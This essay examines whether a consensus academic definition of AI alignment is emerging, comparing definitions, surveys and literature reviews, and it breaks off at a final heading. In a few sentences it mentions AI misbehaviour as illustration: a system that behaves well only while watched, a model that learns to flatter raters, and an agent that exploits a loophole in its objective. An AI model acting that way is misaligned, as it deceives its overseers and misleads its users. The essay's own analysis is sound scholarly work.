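# Is a Consensus Academic Definition of AI Alignment Emerging?

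## What it would mean for scholars to agree on a definition of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. The term also names the field that studies this problem, and researchers call a system "aligned" when it acts this way. Work on alignment includes both teaching chatbots to follow instructions and trying to ensure that a future system more capable than its makers would not take power from them. Whether scholars are settling on a single meaning is an empirical question, but answering it requires first deciding what would count as agreement.

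Many published definitions of alignment sound alike. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a jointly written research agenda, a common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its human creators or operators intended. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, quote another from the machine-learning literature, under which AI systems must "adhere to or act in accordance with human values". A reader could easily mistake these two for the same idea.

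The two definitions lead to different conclusions in a simple case. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, imagine a developer, Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark does not change course when he finds out. By the first definition the recommender is aligned, since it does what its creator intended. By the second it is misaligned, at least if human values include some preference for a less divided society. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. Mark's model has *direct alignment*, because its goals are consistent with those of its operator, but lacks *social alignment*, because its goals conflict with those of the wider society it affects. They contrast Mark with Ted, who wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias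 and removes race from the training data, but the program picks up correlates such as names and addresses. Ted's program does not do what he intended, so it is misaligned even by the first definition.

Small differences in wording can change whether Mark's recommender counts as aligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the problem's common definition: getting AI to act in accordance with human intentions *or* values. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) has intentions *and* values. Read strictly, the first definition includes Mark's recommender and the second excludes it. Probably nobody meant the choice of conjunction to matter, and writers who use the formula usually don't need to choose.

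*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that judging whether a system is aligned requires first specifying what it is supposed to match, then checking whether it does. Harm is not a reliable test, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. On this view, polarisation alone does not show that the recommender is misaligned.

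### A relation with two open places

Something is aligned with something else, just as a line is parallel to another line. Jha and colleagues also start from the observation that calling x aligned with y places the two in some kind of agreement, so any definition of AI alignment has to state what x and y are. Here, x is the *object* of alignment and y is the *target*.

Agreeing on the object of alignment is harder than it looks, because "the AI" can mean several things. Jha and colleagues, who distinguish three ideals of alignment, find that authors often disagree about what they want to align as well as what to align it to. One author means a model's measurable outputs. Another means the goals a system pursues, which its outputs might hide. A third means the deployed system together with its users and the institutions around it, in which case a perfectly obedient model can still be part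 of a misaligned whole.

The object of alignment can also narrow without anyone arguing that it should. The common definition in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers goals, values and behaviours. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice research deals with behaviour. Much current research therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

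It also matters where scholars draw the boundary of the thing they are judging. Suppose system A builds system B, and B turns out badly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on the dangers of advanced AI, counts this against A's alignment only if the problem came from A's objectives. Someone judging the whole deployed arrangement would presumably count it regardless.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) provides the standard classification of possible targets for alignment. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also noticed that similar-sounding formulas referred to different things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles referred to human values, and a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues referred to the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguished six possible targets, which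 the table applies to a video app with a single user.

| Target | The system does what … | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Asked for "more like this", it plays forty near-copies of one clip |
| Expressed intentions | the user means it to do | It plays other clips on the same subject |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows a preference for | The user tends to watch until two in the morning, so it keeps playing |
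| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | It stops at midnight, as the user would choose after seeing the effects of lost sleep |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | It stops at midnight even if the user, fully informed, would rather go on |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | It refuses to show a clip that humiliates a stranger, though the user would enjoy it |

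Gabriel orders the targets of alignment as an argument, with the failings of one leading to the next. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for, or when a game-playing agent circled endlessly for points and never finished its boat race. Gabriel did find a "relatively clear consensus" among technical researchers that such extreme literalism is undesirable. Intentions are a better target, but people intend foolish and harmful things, and a very fast system will encounter situations about which its user has formed no intention.

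Revealed preferences are attractive because a machine can observe them. But they have a technical weakness that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy: any observed behaviour is the best choice under a large set of reward functions (numerical scorings of outcomes), so observation alone cannot identify the right one. People also choose things that hurt them, and people who have had very little may learn to want very little. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors, but, as David Hume saw, a well-informed and perfectly efficient person can still want to do harm. An AI aligned with a person's interests would not help them harm themselves, but it could still help them steal, since theft may well be in the thief's interest. Gabriel settles on values, or more precisely on principles that rest on people's beliefs about value, because these can cover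 rights, justice, animals and people not yet born. It is still hard to decide which values to use and who gets to choose them.

Korinek and Balwit mention the six in a footnote as alternative definitions "with similar flavor" and focus on *whose* goals count. Both distinctions concern the target of alignment, and an author can specify one carefully while neglecting the other. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out that most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent, a setting in which the question of whose goals count barely comes up. It does come up in Mark's case, where the wishes of the company, its users and the public conflict.

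### Intent alignment

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system A as *intent aligned* with a human H if and only if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition specifies both the object (what the system is trying to do) and the target (what one person wants).

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains that Christiano means "what H wants" *de dicto*. The system aims at whatever H wants, under that description, and may be wrong about what that is. An assistant that books an aisle seat because it mistakenly believes its user prefers the aisle is still intent aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano put the idea more loosely, as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do", and gave as the stereotypical failure a system that wants paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

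Intent alignment is different from *value alignment*, which means that a system should act in accordance with human values. A value-aligned system might refuse a cruel request that an intent-aligned one would carry out. The two are easy to confuse in conversation, and "intent alignment" itself has more than one definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also quotes a 2020 definition by the researcher Evan Hubinger, for whom an agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is aligned with humans. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the behavioural objective is, roughly, the goal that the agent's conduct appears to serve. Hubinger's definition depends on where that goal would lead if something pursued it perfectly, not on what the agent is trying to do. It also contains the word "aligned", so it needs another definition to specify what counts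 as aligned with humans.

### A short history of the term

The vocabulary of alignment dates from about 2014, long after Wiener raised his worry about purposes. The researcher davidad, answering the forum question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces "AI alignment" to a longer phrase, "the value alignment problem", in an essay that Stuart Russell published in November 2014. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. On 8 December 2014, the Cambridge research centre CSER reported in a news item, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, that he had urged researchers to rethink the goals of their work. In a related essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists and other thinkers, Russell wrote about aligning a mathematical function, the machine's utility function (the score it tries to maximise), with human values. He argued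 that if the two are not well aligned, the machine's decisions could be "ineffably stupid", however well it calculates.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with superhuman AI, applied the word to a whole system. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and a footnote adds that "the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful target than human interests. Strictly, this definition doesn't cover Mark's recommender, which is not smarter than a human. Yudkowsky (2016) used the short phrase in the title of a Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, and asked whether one could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to move a single strawberry onto a plate safely. The example has little to do with human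 values, because the hard part was getting a powerful machine to do a particular thing without disaster.

Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and describe how academics and companies adopted it over the following years. Its meaning widened as they did. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI wrote that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and concluded that they "are not aligned with their users". Here, alignment meant that an existing product's output matched what its users wanted. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher critical of this change, people had invented the term to name a much narrower problem, the hard technical one of building an AI that people could safely trust to act on their behalf when human survival was at stake.

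### Concept, conception and three levels of agreement

Philosophers distinguish a *concept*, which is a general idea that people share, from a *conception*, which is one detailed interpretation of it. John Rawls applied the distinction to justice. Two people may share the concept, agreeing that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons, but hold rival conceptions because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. Some disputes of this sort may never end, and the philosopher W. B. Gallie called the concepts involved "essentially contested". Gabriel draws the same kind of contrast within value alignment. A minimalist conception requires tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, while a maximalist one requires the correct or best scheme across a whole society.

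Scholars could therefore agree about alignment at three levels, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest form of agreement is a **shared word**. Researchers put "alignment" in their titles and recognise one another as members of a field, which is enough to sustain conferences and journals. But a word can spread by picking up new meanings (linguists call this polysemy), and then its popularity is, if anything, evidence against agreement.

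A **shared core formula** would require more agreement. Most authors would have to accept a short phrase, roughly "AI that acts in accordance with human intentions or values", as a fair statement of the subject. That would be agreement on the concept. It would exclude a system that ignores what everybody wants and values, which no one considers aligned, but it would not settle Mark's case.

Scholars would agree on a definition if they had a **shared specification**, meaning that they filled in the formula the same way: which object, which target, whose values, and what test shows that the object matches the target. This is agreement on a conception, and much of the difficulty lies here. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the word "alignment" itself because it suggests two well-defined things lying flush. They say this picture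 hides, among other things, the choice between individual and collective preferences, the mathematical difficulty of combining many people's preferences into one, and the fact that a system aligned in one context may not be aligned in another. The test is also hard to specify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that definitions that depend on outcomes must specify how long to wait for them. Others doubt that scholars should look for a single specification. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* proposes treating value alignment as a class of problems.

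A definition adopted for one document is weak evidence of agreement at any of these levels. An author may write "by alignment we mean X" because the paper needs some definition, without thinking that anyone else should use it.

Calling a consensus "emerging" also implies that agreement has grown. Showing this requires evidence from at least two dates, preferably from the same kind of source measured in the same way. In 2023 *AI Alignment* stated that no definition was universally accepted, and in 2025 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described many definitions, not all of them compatible. These statements give no sign of convergence, but neither is a measurement. The share of scholars who agree is a better measure than the number of definitions, because a field that grows tenfold will produce more definitions even if a rising share of its members agree.

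The connotations of a term can also reverse. In *Alignment and safety part one*, a researcher recalls writing in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk. More recently, a colleague told the researcher, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". One conversation doesn't show that usage has changed across the field, but a survey that counted only how often people said "alignment" would not detect such a change.

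## What systematic reviews of the literature say about definitions

A systematic review can show what researchers mean by "alignment" as well as how often they use the word. Reviewers search a database with stated keywords, select papers by stated rules and record what each one contains, so others can check the procedure. The review most relevant to definitions is *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, from the University of Bath. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) concluded that researchers "generally agree on the same high-level understanding" of value alignment, but their written definitions are "diverse and often shallow", and some papers contain none.

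### A review of 172 papers

In November 2023 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for English-language computer-science papers on value alignment and human preferences. The early results suggested that virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems also mattered, so they searched again with those keywords. In total they found 734 papers and kept 128 after screening. They then looked up 75 works cited in those papers and kept 44, which brought the collection to 172.

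One person did all the coding, which means attaching labels to passages of text. The coder labelled the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers, and the full text of 85 that dealt with putting value alignment into practice. The coder created the labels while reading, and the team gradually grouped them into six themes: the motives and approaches of researchers, the challenges they face, the nature of values, the cognitive processes of humans and machines, teamwork between the two, and the design of value-aligned systems. The share of papers dealing with each theme stayed broadly steady over the years. McKinlay and colleagues infer that these are lasting problems. That seems fair, but researchers can work on the same topics for a decade and still define their field differently.

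Their evidence on definitions consists of examples. Some authors, such as Sanneman and Shah, treat value alignment as the coordination of objective functions, the numerical scores that agents try to maximise. The reviewers think this approach probably stems from an influential 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing in advance what the human finds rewarding. Others, including Vamplew and colleagues, state a broad goal, which the reviewers criticise for giving no direction on how to achieve it. Serramia, Sierra and their co-authors define value alignment as a relation between values and norms, the rules governing how agents behave, so their definition concerns the alignment of rules rather than AI systems.

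These definitions give different results for Mark's recommender, which maximised engagement as its developer wanted and polarised its users. Its objective function matches Mark's, so it is aligned with him under the definition by objective functions. It probably fails the broad goal of acting in accordance with human values, although that goal includes no procedure for finding out. A researcher who studied norms might ask whether the platform's rules, such as a limit on how often it may repeat a political clip, promote people's values, without judging the recommender itself.

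McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) changed their minds about how far apart these definitions are. In the preprint, they described one definition, focused on "norm preference", as seemingly far removed from the others in the literature. In the journal version, they dropped that judgement, wrote of definitions "more focused on alignment between norms and values", and cited three papers instead of one, which together form a small line of research.

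*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* also names three papers that leave value alignment undefined, which it calls problematic because readers cannot tell how their authors interpreted the problem. But its passage on definitions names about ten papers and gives no proportions, so undefined uses could make up a tenth of the literature or half of it. The data are public, according to the University of Bath's page for the paper, so another team could try to count the undefined uses.

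More generally, McKinlay and colleagues observed that authors throughout the literature used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the target of alignment. The reviewers suggest distinguishing them: values are the most general, goals are what values become in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among options. For example, someone who values health might form the goal of sleeping more, and so prefer a video app that stops at midnight. An app that learned only the preference would have no basis for deciding what to do on a night when its user was already ill and awake.

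The papers did share some assumptions. Most defined values using the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts human values into a small number of types found across cultures. The reviewers attribute the theory's popularity to good empirical support and a structure that suits machine implementation. Most papers also considered alignment between only two agents, and about a quarter of the 172 cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for his work on superintelligence. Authors disagreed about ethics, making conflicting claims for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and several doubted that any single theory would be enough.

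Researchers also lacked a common test. Most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, and authors usually built a new simulation or reused one of their own. In one simulation, the public civility game, an agent learns to throw a bag of rubbish towards a bin instead of into another agent's path. The reviewers object that the game offers no real alternative behaviour that someone with different values might consider aligned. They suggest two reasons for the lack of standard scenarios. First, it is hard to invent a scenario simple enough to run many times that still has no obviously correct answer. Second, because the meaning of value alignment is unclear, authors struggle to judge whether someone else's scenario tests what they themselves mean by it.

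### How the selection of papers affects the findings

The reviewers restricted their search to computer science because "value alignment" matched irrelevant papers in engineering and mathematics. The filter kept papers with several subject tags if one was computer science, but it removed papers that Scopus had classified only under philosophy, law or the social sciences, where one would expect other definitions. The review therefore probably understates how much definitions vary across academia, though it did include work that drew on philosophy, economics and psychology.

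The search was also limited to *value* alignment, a phrase that researchers who write about intent alignment, or about keeping control of very capable systems, may never use. The reviewers accepted only papers in their final published form, whereas much of the field's writing appears as preprints and forum posts. Checking bibliographies could recover some of this literature, but the reviewers did not go on to search the bibliographies of the papers they added.

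The end date matters more for whether a consensus is emerging. The article came out in March 2026, but its systematic search stopped in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so the review does not cover any later convergence or further split in usage.

The effect of the inclusion rule is harder to work out. To enter the collection, a paper had to both attempt a definition of value alignment and discuss the challenges of achieving it. This rule favours papers that define their terms, so missing definitions are presumably more common in the wider literature than in the review. It may also exaggerate the variety of definitions, because it excludes papers that rely on the standard formula without comment but readily admits those that propose a new definition. The reviewers seem to have applied the rule loosely, though, since they list Siebert and colleagues' 2022 paper among the studies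 in their survey but also give it as one of their three examples of a missing definition.

Because only one person coded the papers, the review can't report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often people labelling the same material choose the same labels. This makes its claims about what is "often" or "generally" the case less reliable, and a second reader might well disagree with the judgement "shallow". The claim that incompatible definitions exist is hardly affected, since anyone can look up the cited papers. The claim that researchers share a broad understanding has the least support, because the reviewers cite only one page of a 2019 book by Stuart Russell for it.

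### How three surveys define alignment

Authors of broad surveys have to decide what alignment is before they can decide what to cover. Tianhao Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, wrote that there was no consensus on the definition of AI alignment, or on many of the field's other key terms. They sorted the existing definitions into three kinds:

- Definitions of what alignment is in itself, such as Christiano's intent alignment.
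- Definitions by the relationship between AI and humans, such as Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" and his "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly).
- Definitions by the problems to be solved, such as avoiding harmful side effects, withstanding adversaries, exploring safely and learning values.

"Large Language Model Alignment: A Survey" calls Christiano's definition too general, because almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. It instead defines alignment as ensuring that both the outer and inner objectives of AI agents match human values. Outer objectives are the ones designers specify, and inner objectives are the ones the trained system actually pursues. For example, a program trained to win a game might learn to exploit a loophole that satisfies the specified objective but violates the spirit of the game.

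This distinction weakens their objection to Christiano. If a system's inner objectives can differ from the ones its designers chose, then not every model is trying to do what its creators want, so Christiano's definition does exclude some models. Tianhao Shen and colleagues later use nearly his words to explain inner alignment, saying the model should be "intrinsically trying to do what its designer wants it to do".

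The survey has a similar difficulty with outer alignment, which it describes as ensuring that training objectives match human values and then, "in other words", as matching the objective to the goal of its designer. These differ in Mark's case, since the recommender's training objective matched his goal but not the public's values. The survey also changes what has to be aligned. In the introduction, alignment means that a system's *outputs* are in line with human values, but the formal definition concerns its *objectives*. A system that behaved well only while people were watching could satisfy the first definition for a long time without satisfying the second.

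Tianhao Shen and colleagues admit that their definition is "somewhat imprecise" because it leaves human values undefined, and they attribute this to the social and technical difficulty of the subject. For language models, they adopt Anthropic's more practical standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

*AI Alignment*, the 2023 survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, found no universally accepted definition and presents its own as an explicit choice. It defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and divides this aim into four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). An aligned system should work reliably in varied conditions, reason in ways people can understand, remain under human direction and respect society's norms. The survey treats these principles as intermediate objectives rather than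 ends in themselves.

Ji and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues for their basic definition, but the two definitions differ. The passage they quote from Leike's paper asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with *user* intentions, while their own definition refers to the intentions and values of humanity. They may have seen this as a harmless generalisation, but a reader who followed only the citations would conclude that both groups used the same definition. An agent that followed its user's intentions but violated humanity's values would meet Leike's definition and fail theirs.

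The survey's definition barely changed in the 2024 revision, which kept the four principles and the statement that there is no universally accepted definition. In 2023, ethicality required a system to uphold "universally acknowledged norms and values". The revision changed this to "human norms and values". The new wording drops the claim that everyone acknowledges the same norms, which fits the survey's remark elsewhere that universally consistent human values may not exist. But the summary of the principles still referred to "global moral standards".

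The two 2023 surveys also disagree about how to divide up the subject. Tianhao Shen and colleagues build the distinction between outer and inner objectives into their definition. Ji and colleagues report criticism that the distinction is ambiguous and understood in different ways, so they organise the field around practical activities, including governance (the rules and institutions that oversee AI). McKinlay and colleagues excluded governance papers when choosing what to read in full.

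Hua Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, worked from a much larger collection than the Bath team. From an initial pool of 34,213 publications, they selected 411, which thirteen researchers coded. Most were published between January 2019 and January 2024, and their fields included machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. The team found that authors often used "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably, without explaining the differences. To distinguish these terms, the team used Gabriel's six targets, and followed him in choosing values as the goal of alignment.

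However, they use "human values" very broadly. They sorted the values they found in the literature with an extended version of Schwartz's theory and arrived at 69 examples, which include honesty and fairness but also accuracy, productivity and convenience. On this reading, a programmer who makes a translation model more accurate is aligning it with a human value, and it is hard to think of an improvement that would not count. The list also includes some values that people would ordinarily call moral, such as loyalty and protecting the environment, which none of the 411 papers examined.

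Hua Shen and colleagues do not always define alignment in terms of values either. Their introduction quotes an earlier definition, under which an AI should produce the outcomes that its creator or user intended, without undesirable side effects on individuals or society. This definition combines intention with a limit on harm, and Mark's recommender would violate that limit. They also argue that alignment should run in both directions, with people learning to understand, criticise and adapt to AI while developers fit AI to people. The other surveys do not include this in their definitions.

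### What repeated statements of "no consensus" prove

Placed side by side, the formulas in these works are much more alike than the statements about disagreement would lead one to expect.

| Work | Core formula, in brief | Object of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| McKinlay and colleagues, on the general understanding | Agents act in ways aligned with humans and their values | Actions |
| Tianhao Shen and colleagues | Outer and inner objectives match human values | Objectives in the definition, outputs in the introduction |
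| *AI Alignment* | Systems behave in line with human intentions and values | Mostly behaviour, sometimes objectives |
| Hua Shen and colleagues | AI matches the values of the people and groups it affects | Mainly outputs |

Human values appear in every row, and the works share a core formula, or nearly do. The object of alignment varies much more, both between the works and within some of them.

The statements of disagreement also differ in strength. Ji and colleagues say that no definition is *universally* accepted, which would be true even if nineteen out of twenty researchers agreed on one. Tianhao Shen and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is "no consensus", but they support it with a few examples and don't estimate how many people hold each view.

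Researchers who write surveys also have a reason to emphasise confusion. McKinlay and colleagues set out to provide a shared interpretation of alignment and ended by proposing their own definition of it as an ongoing process between humans and machines. Hua Shen and colleagues open by calling the lack of clear definitions a significant obstacle, then offer a framework to remove it. Their observations may still be true, but a remark that explains why a paper was worth writing is weaker evidence than a count made by someone with no definition to recommend.

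These four works are also not independent of one another. Ji and colleagues and Hua Shen's team both use Gabriel's classification to explain how the possible targets differ, and McKinlay and colleagues cite him for the point that values, goals and preferences are not equivalent. Both Shen teams quote the same warning by Norbert Wiener, followed by different passages from Stuart Russell on aligning machines with human values. A researcher who learned from such sources that the terminology was confused would be likely to notice confusion and repeat the point. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the same period, since two of the surveys first appeared in 2023 and the other two collected literature only up to November 2023 and January 2024. The publication dates, which run from 2023 to 2026, therefore don't show three years of continuing disagreement.

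The observation that authors use different alignment targets interchangeably is better evidence, because it describes what people did in their papers. The Bath team saw this in 172 papers and Hua Shen's team in 411, using different search methods, though the collections may overlap. Authors who treat "intentions" and "values" as synonyms may have no settled idea of what they are aligning a system with, or they may share a loose idea that is adequate for their experiments. When a model has to answer a harmless question politely, what the user intends matches what people value.

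## What research papers specify and what they leave out

When reviewers call a field's definitions diverse or shallow, readers can't tell how many papers fit that description. Two studies come closer to a count because each assessed every paper in a collection using the same questions. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers on language technology and found that about a quarter of the abstracts did not make clear what behaviour the researchers wanted from AI. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and report that 79% neither defined nor described values.

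### Ten things called alignment

Dönmez and Falenska, of the University of Stuttgart, were interested in "sociotechnical alignment", meaning whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable. They took the papers they studied from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research in computational linguistics. It had 37,260 entries dated between 2022 and 5 August 2025, of which 34,135 had an English abstract. A program kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords, including "align", "value", "prefer" and "feedback". The researchers then sorted these by topic and dropped the groups that were mainly about something else, such as medical applications or machine translation, which left 790.

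Three master's students read the titles and abstracts of all 790 papers. They judged that 497 were about alignment and that the rest, more than a third of the papers that had passed both filters, were not. Of the 497, they judged that 291 had a social side and 206 were purely technical. Ten of the 291 involved images or other media besides text, and excluding them left the final 281.

The students labelled each paper with the behaviour its authors wanted from a system, such as safety or fairness, or with "underspecified" if the abstract didn't clearly state one. Confusingly, Dönmez and Falenska call this behaviour the "alignment target", and use "normative concept" for what the system should match, such as people's values. "Underspecified" was the most common label, with 69 papers, followed by safety with 62, culture with 33, personalisation with 31, and moral or ethical behaviour with 26.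 Only 15 papers received the label "value". One paper was about humour and another about the length of a model's answers.

The researchers also used a program to group the 281 abstracts by vocabulary, placing each in the cluster it fitted best. The last column of the table roughly describes what success would look like in each cluster.

| Cluster | Papers | An aligned model … |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, truthfulness and stereotypes | 45 | treats social groups alike |
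| Learning from human feedback | 39 | gives answers that people rate highly |
| Preference data and the ranking of answers | 36 | ranks answers as people would |
| Jailbreaks and safety | 32 | refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it |
| Theories and datasets of values | 28 | gives answers that fit a profile of human values |
| Personalisation | 25 | suits the particular user |
| Moral beliefs | 22 | judges moral dilemmas as people do |
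| Multilingual training | 21 | behaves as well in one language as in another |
| Factuality and consistency in dialogue | 17 | gets facts right and doesn't contradict itself |
| Culture | 16 | fits the norms of a given culture |

A single model could easily pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model that tells ethnic jokes to a user who enjoys them would pass a test of personalisation but fail a test of bias. The personalisation cluster includes a 2024 paper by Yu, Li and Xu on "popularity-aligned" language models, which predict which responses will be popular on social media. Mark's recommender might well count as aligned by a similar standard.

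Some critics call alignment an "empty signifier" partly because of this variety, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Someone who works on jailbreaks may fully accept that bias matters too, just as a heart specialist and a skin specialist can share an idea of health. The clusters show what people work on, and only sometimes how they would define the field. They are also crude, because they depend on vocabulary and the researchers chose the number of clusters in advance. For example, a paper on teaching a model to make puns ended up in the factuality cluster.

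Dönmez and Falenska provide better evidence from their close reading of papers on values, morals and culture. They sorted these papers by how carefully each explained the concept it relied on. They don't give totals, but a count of the papers they cite shows that 24 based the concept on an established theory, 8 pointed to a theory but adapted it to their own method, and 34 defined it loosely. In the loose group, "values" could mean preferences inferred from human feedback, a ranked set of rules, the priorities of stakeholders, or a pattern in the numbers inside a model. Because the papers in this review were directly about values, one would expect their definitions to be more careful than most.

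The figure of 69 underspecified papers is less secure because it is based on abstracts. A paper may define its terms in the main text, so the students may have marked as missing something that was there. Conversely, a paper labelled "safety" may never explain what safety means, since the label shows only that the word, or something like it, appeared in the abstract. The figure of 69 out of 281 therefore measures how abstracts present research, not how many papers lack a definition of alignment, which the students were not asked to look for.

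### Ninety-four papers on value alignment

Smart and colleagues read whole papers, but chose them differently. They began with four well-known works: a 2017 paper by Christiano and others on learning from human preferences, two papers from Anthropic on building helpful and harmless assistants, and OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. They gathered 576 papers related to value alignment that cited these works and were published between 2016 and 2024, and ranked them by citation count. They then discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94.

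All four starting papers concern training on human preference data. People compare a language model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The annotators answered thirteen questions about each paper. They added the question of whether the paper defined values only after a first pass through the collection, because they had assumed that papers on value alignment would do so. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Another 9% based values on principles, for example from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. 91%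 named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow, and only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who had rated a model's answers.

Using preferences as a stand-in for values matters because people's choices between two answers may not reflect what they value. Someone who values honesty may still pick the more flattering of two comments on their poem. A model trained on many such choices would learn to flatter, and its developers could truthfully report that people preferred its answers. Smart and colleagues argue that relying on preferences brings in assumptions from economics, in particular that a person's values are stable and can be inferred from their behaviour. They classed 87% of the papers as using some form of utility maximisation, which they acknowledge is unsurprising because RLHF works by maximising a reward.

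### How much the annotators agreed

Whether a paper "defines value" is partly a matter of judgement. If a paper only lists honesty and fairness as examples, one reader might call that a description and another might not. Two of five co-authors therefore annotated each paper, and their raw agreement on this question was 75.1%.

Two annotators can agree often without reading the papers if most of their answers are the same. Suppose each annotator labels 79% of papers "no definition" and 21% "definition" at random. Both would choose "no definition" for 62.4% of the papers (0.79 × 0.79) and "definition" for 4.4% (0.21 × 0.21), so they would agree on 66.8% by chance.

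The usual correction, called Cohen's kappa, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.751 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.25. A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Smart and colleagues report 0.22, averaged over four pairs of annotators, who presumably didn't all say "no definition" equally often.

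The finding holds despite the low kappa. If the annotators disagreed about a quarter of the papers, and each found no definition in 79% of all papers, then both found no definition in roughly 67%, only one found a definition in 25%, and both found one in 9%. Even if we count only the papers where both annotators found no definition, two-thirds of the collection left values undefined. The annotators could not agree on which papers did define values. At least one of them saw a definition in about a third of the papers, but both saw one in only a quarter of those.

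The reliability of the other results varies a good deal.

| Result reported by Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| No specific group of people named | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Values neither defined nor described | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| "Thin" account of values, with little social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
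| Values treated as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

The result about preferences is the strongest of the five, and those in the last two rows are weak evidence. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%. They say they don't claim to have built an objective survey. The annotators were critics of the preference-based approach who had written the questions, and people who share an outlook can agree even when they are wrong.

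Dönmez and Falenska got higher agreement on easier questions. Their students practised on two batches of fifty papers and discussed their disagreements after each. Between the batches, the average kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment, and from 0.57 to 0.73 on whether it had a social side. But the researchers report no agreement figures for the behaviour labels, so we don't know whether another reader would have called the same 69 papers underspecified.

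*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers the nearest comparison for whether other fields leave abstract concepts undefined as often. For that study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, which is almost the reverse of the result for values. This is partly because people who build a test have to say what it tests, whereas people who improve a training method can use somebody else's data and leave the definition to whoever made it. But a definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Bean and colleagues classed nearly half of the definitions as contested, and they single out alignment benchmarks as often having this problem, with "harmlessness" as an example.

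### How the starting papers shaped the result

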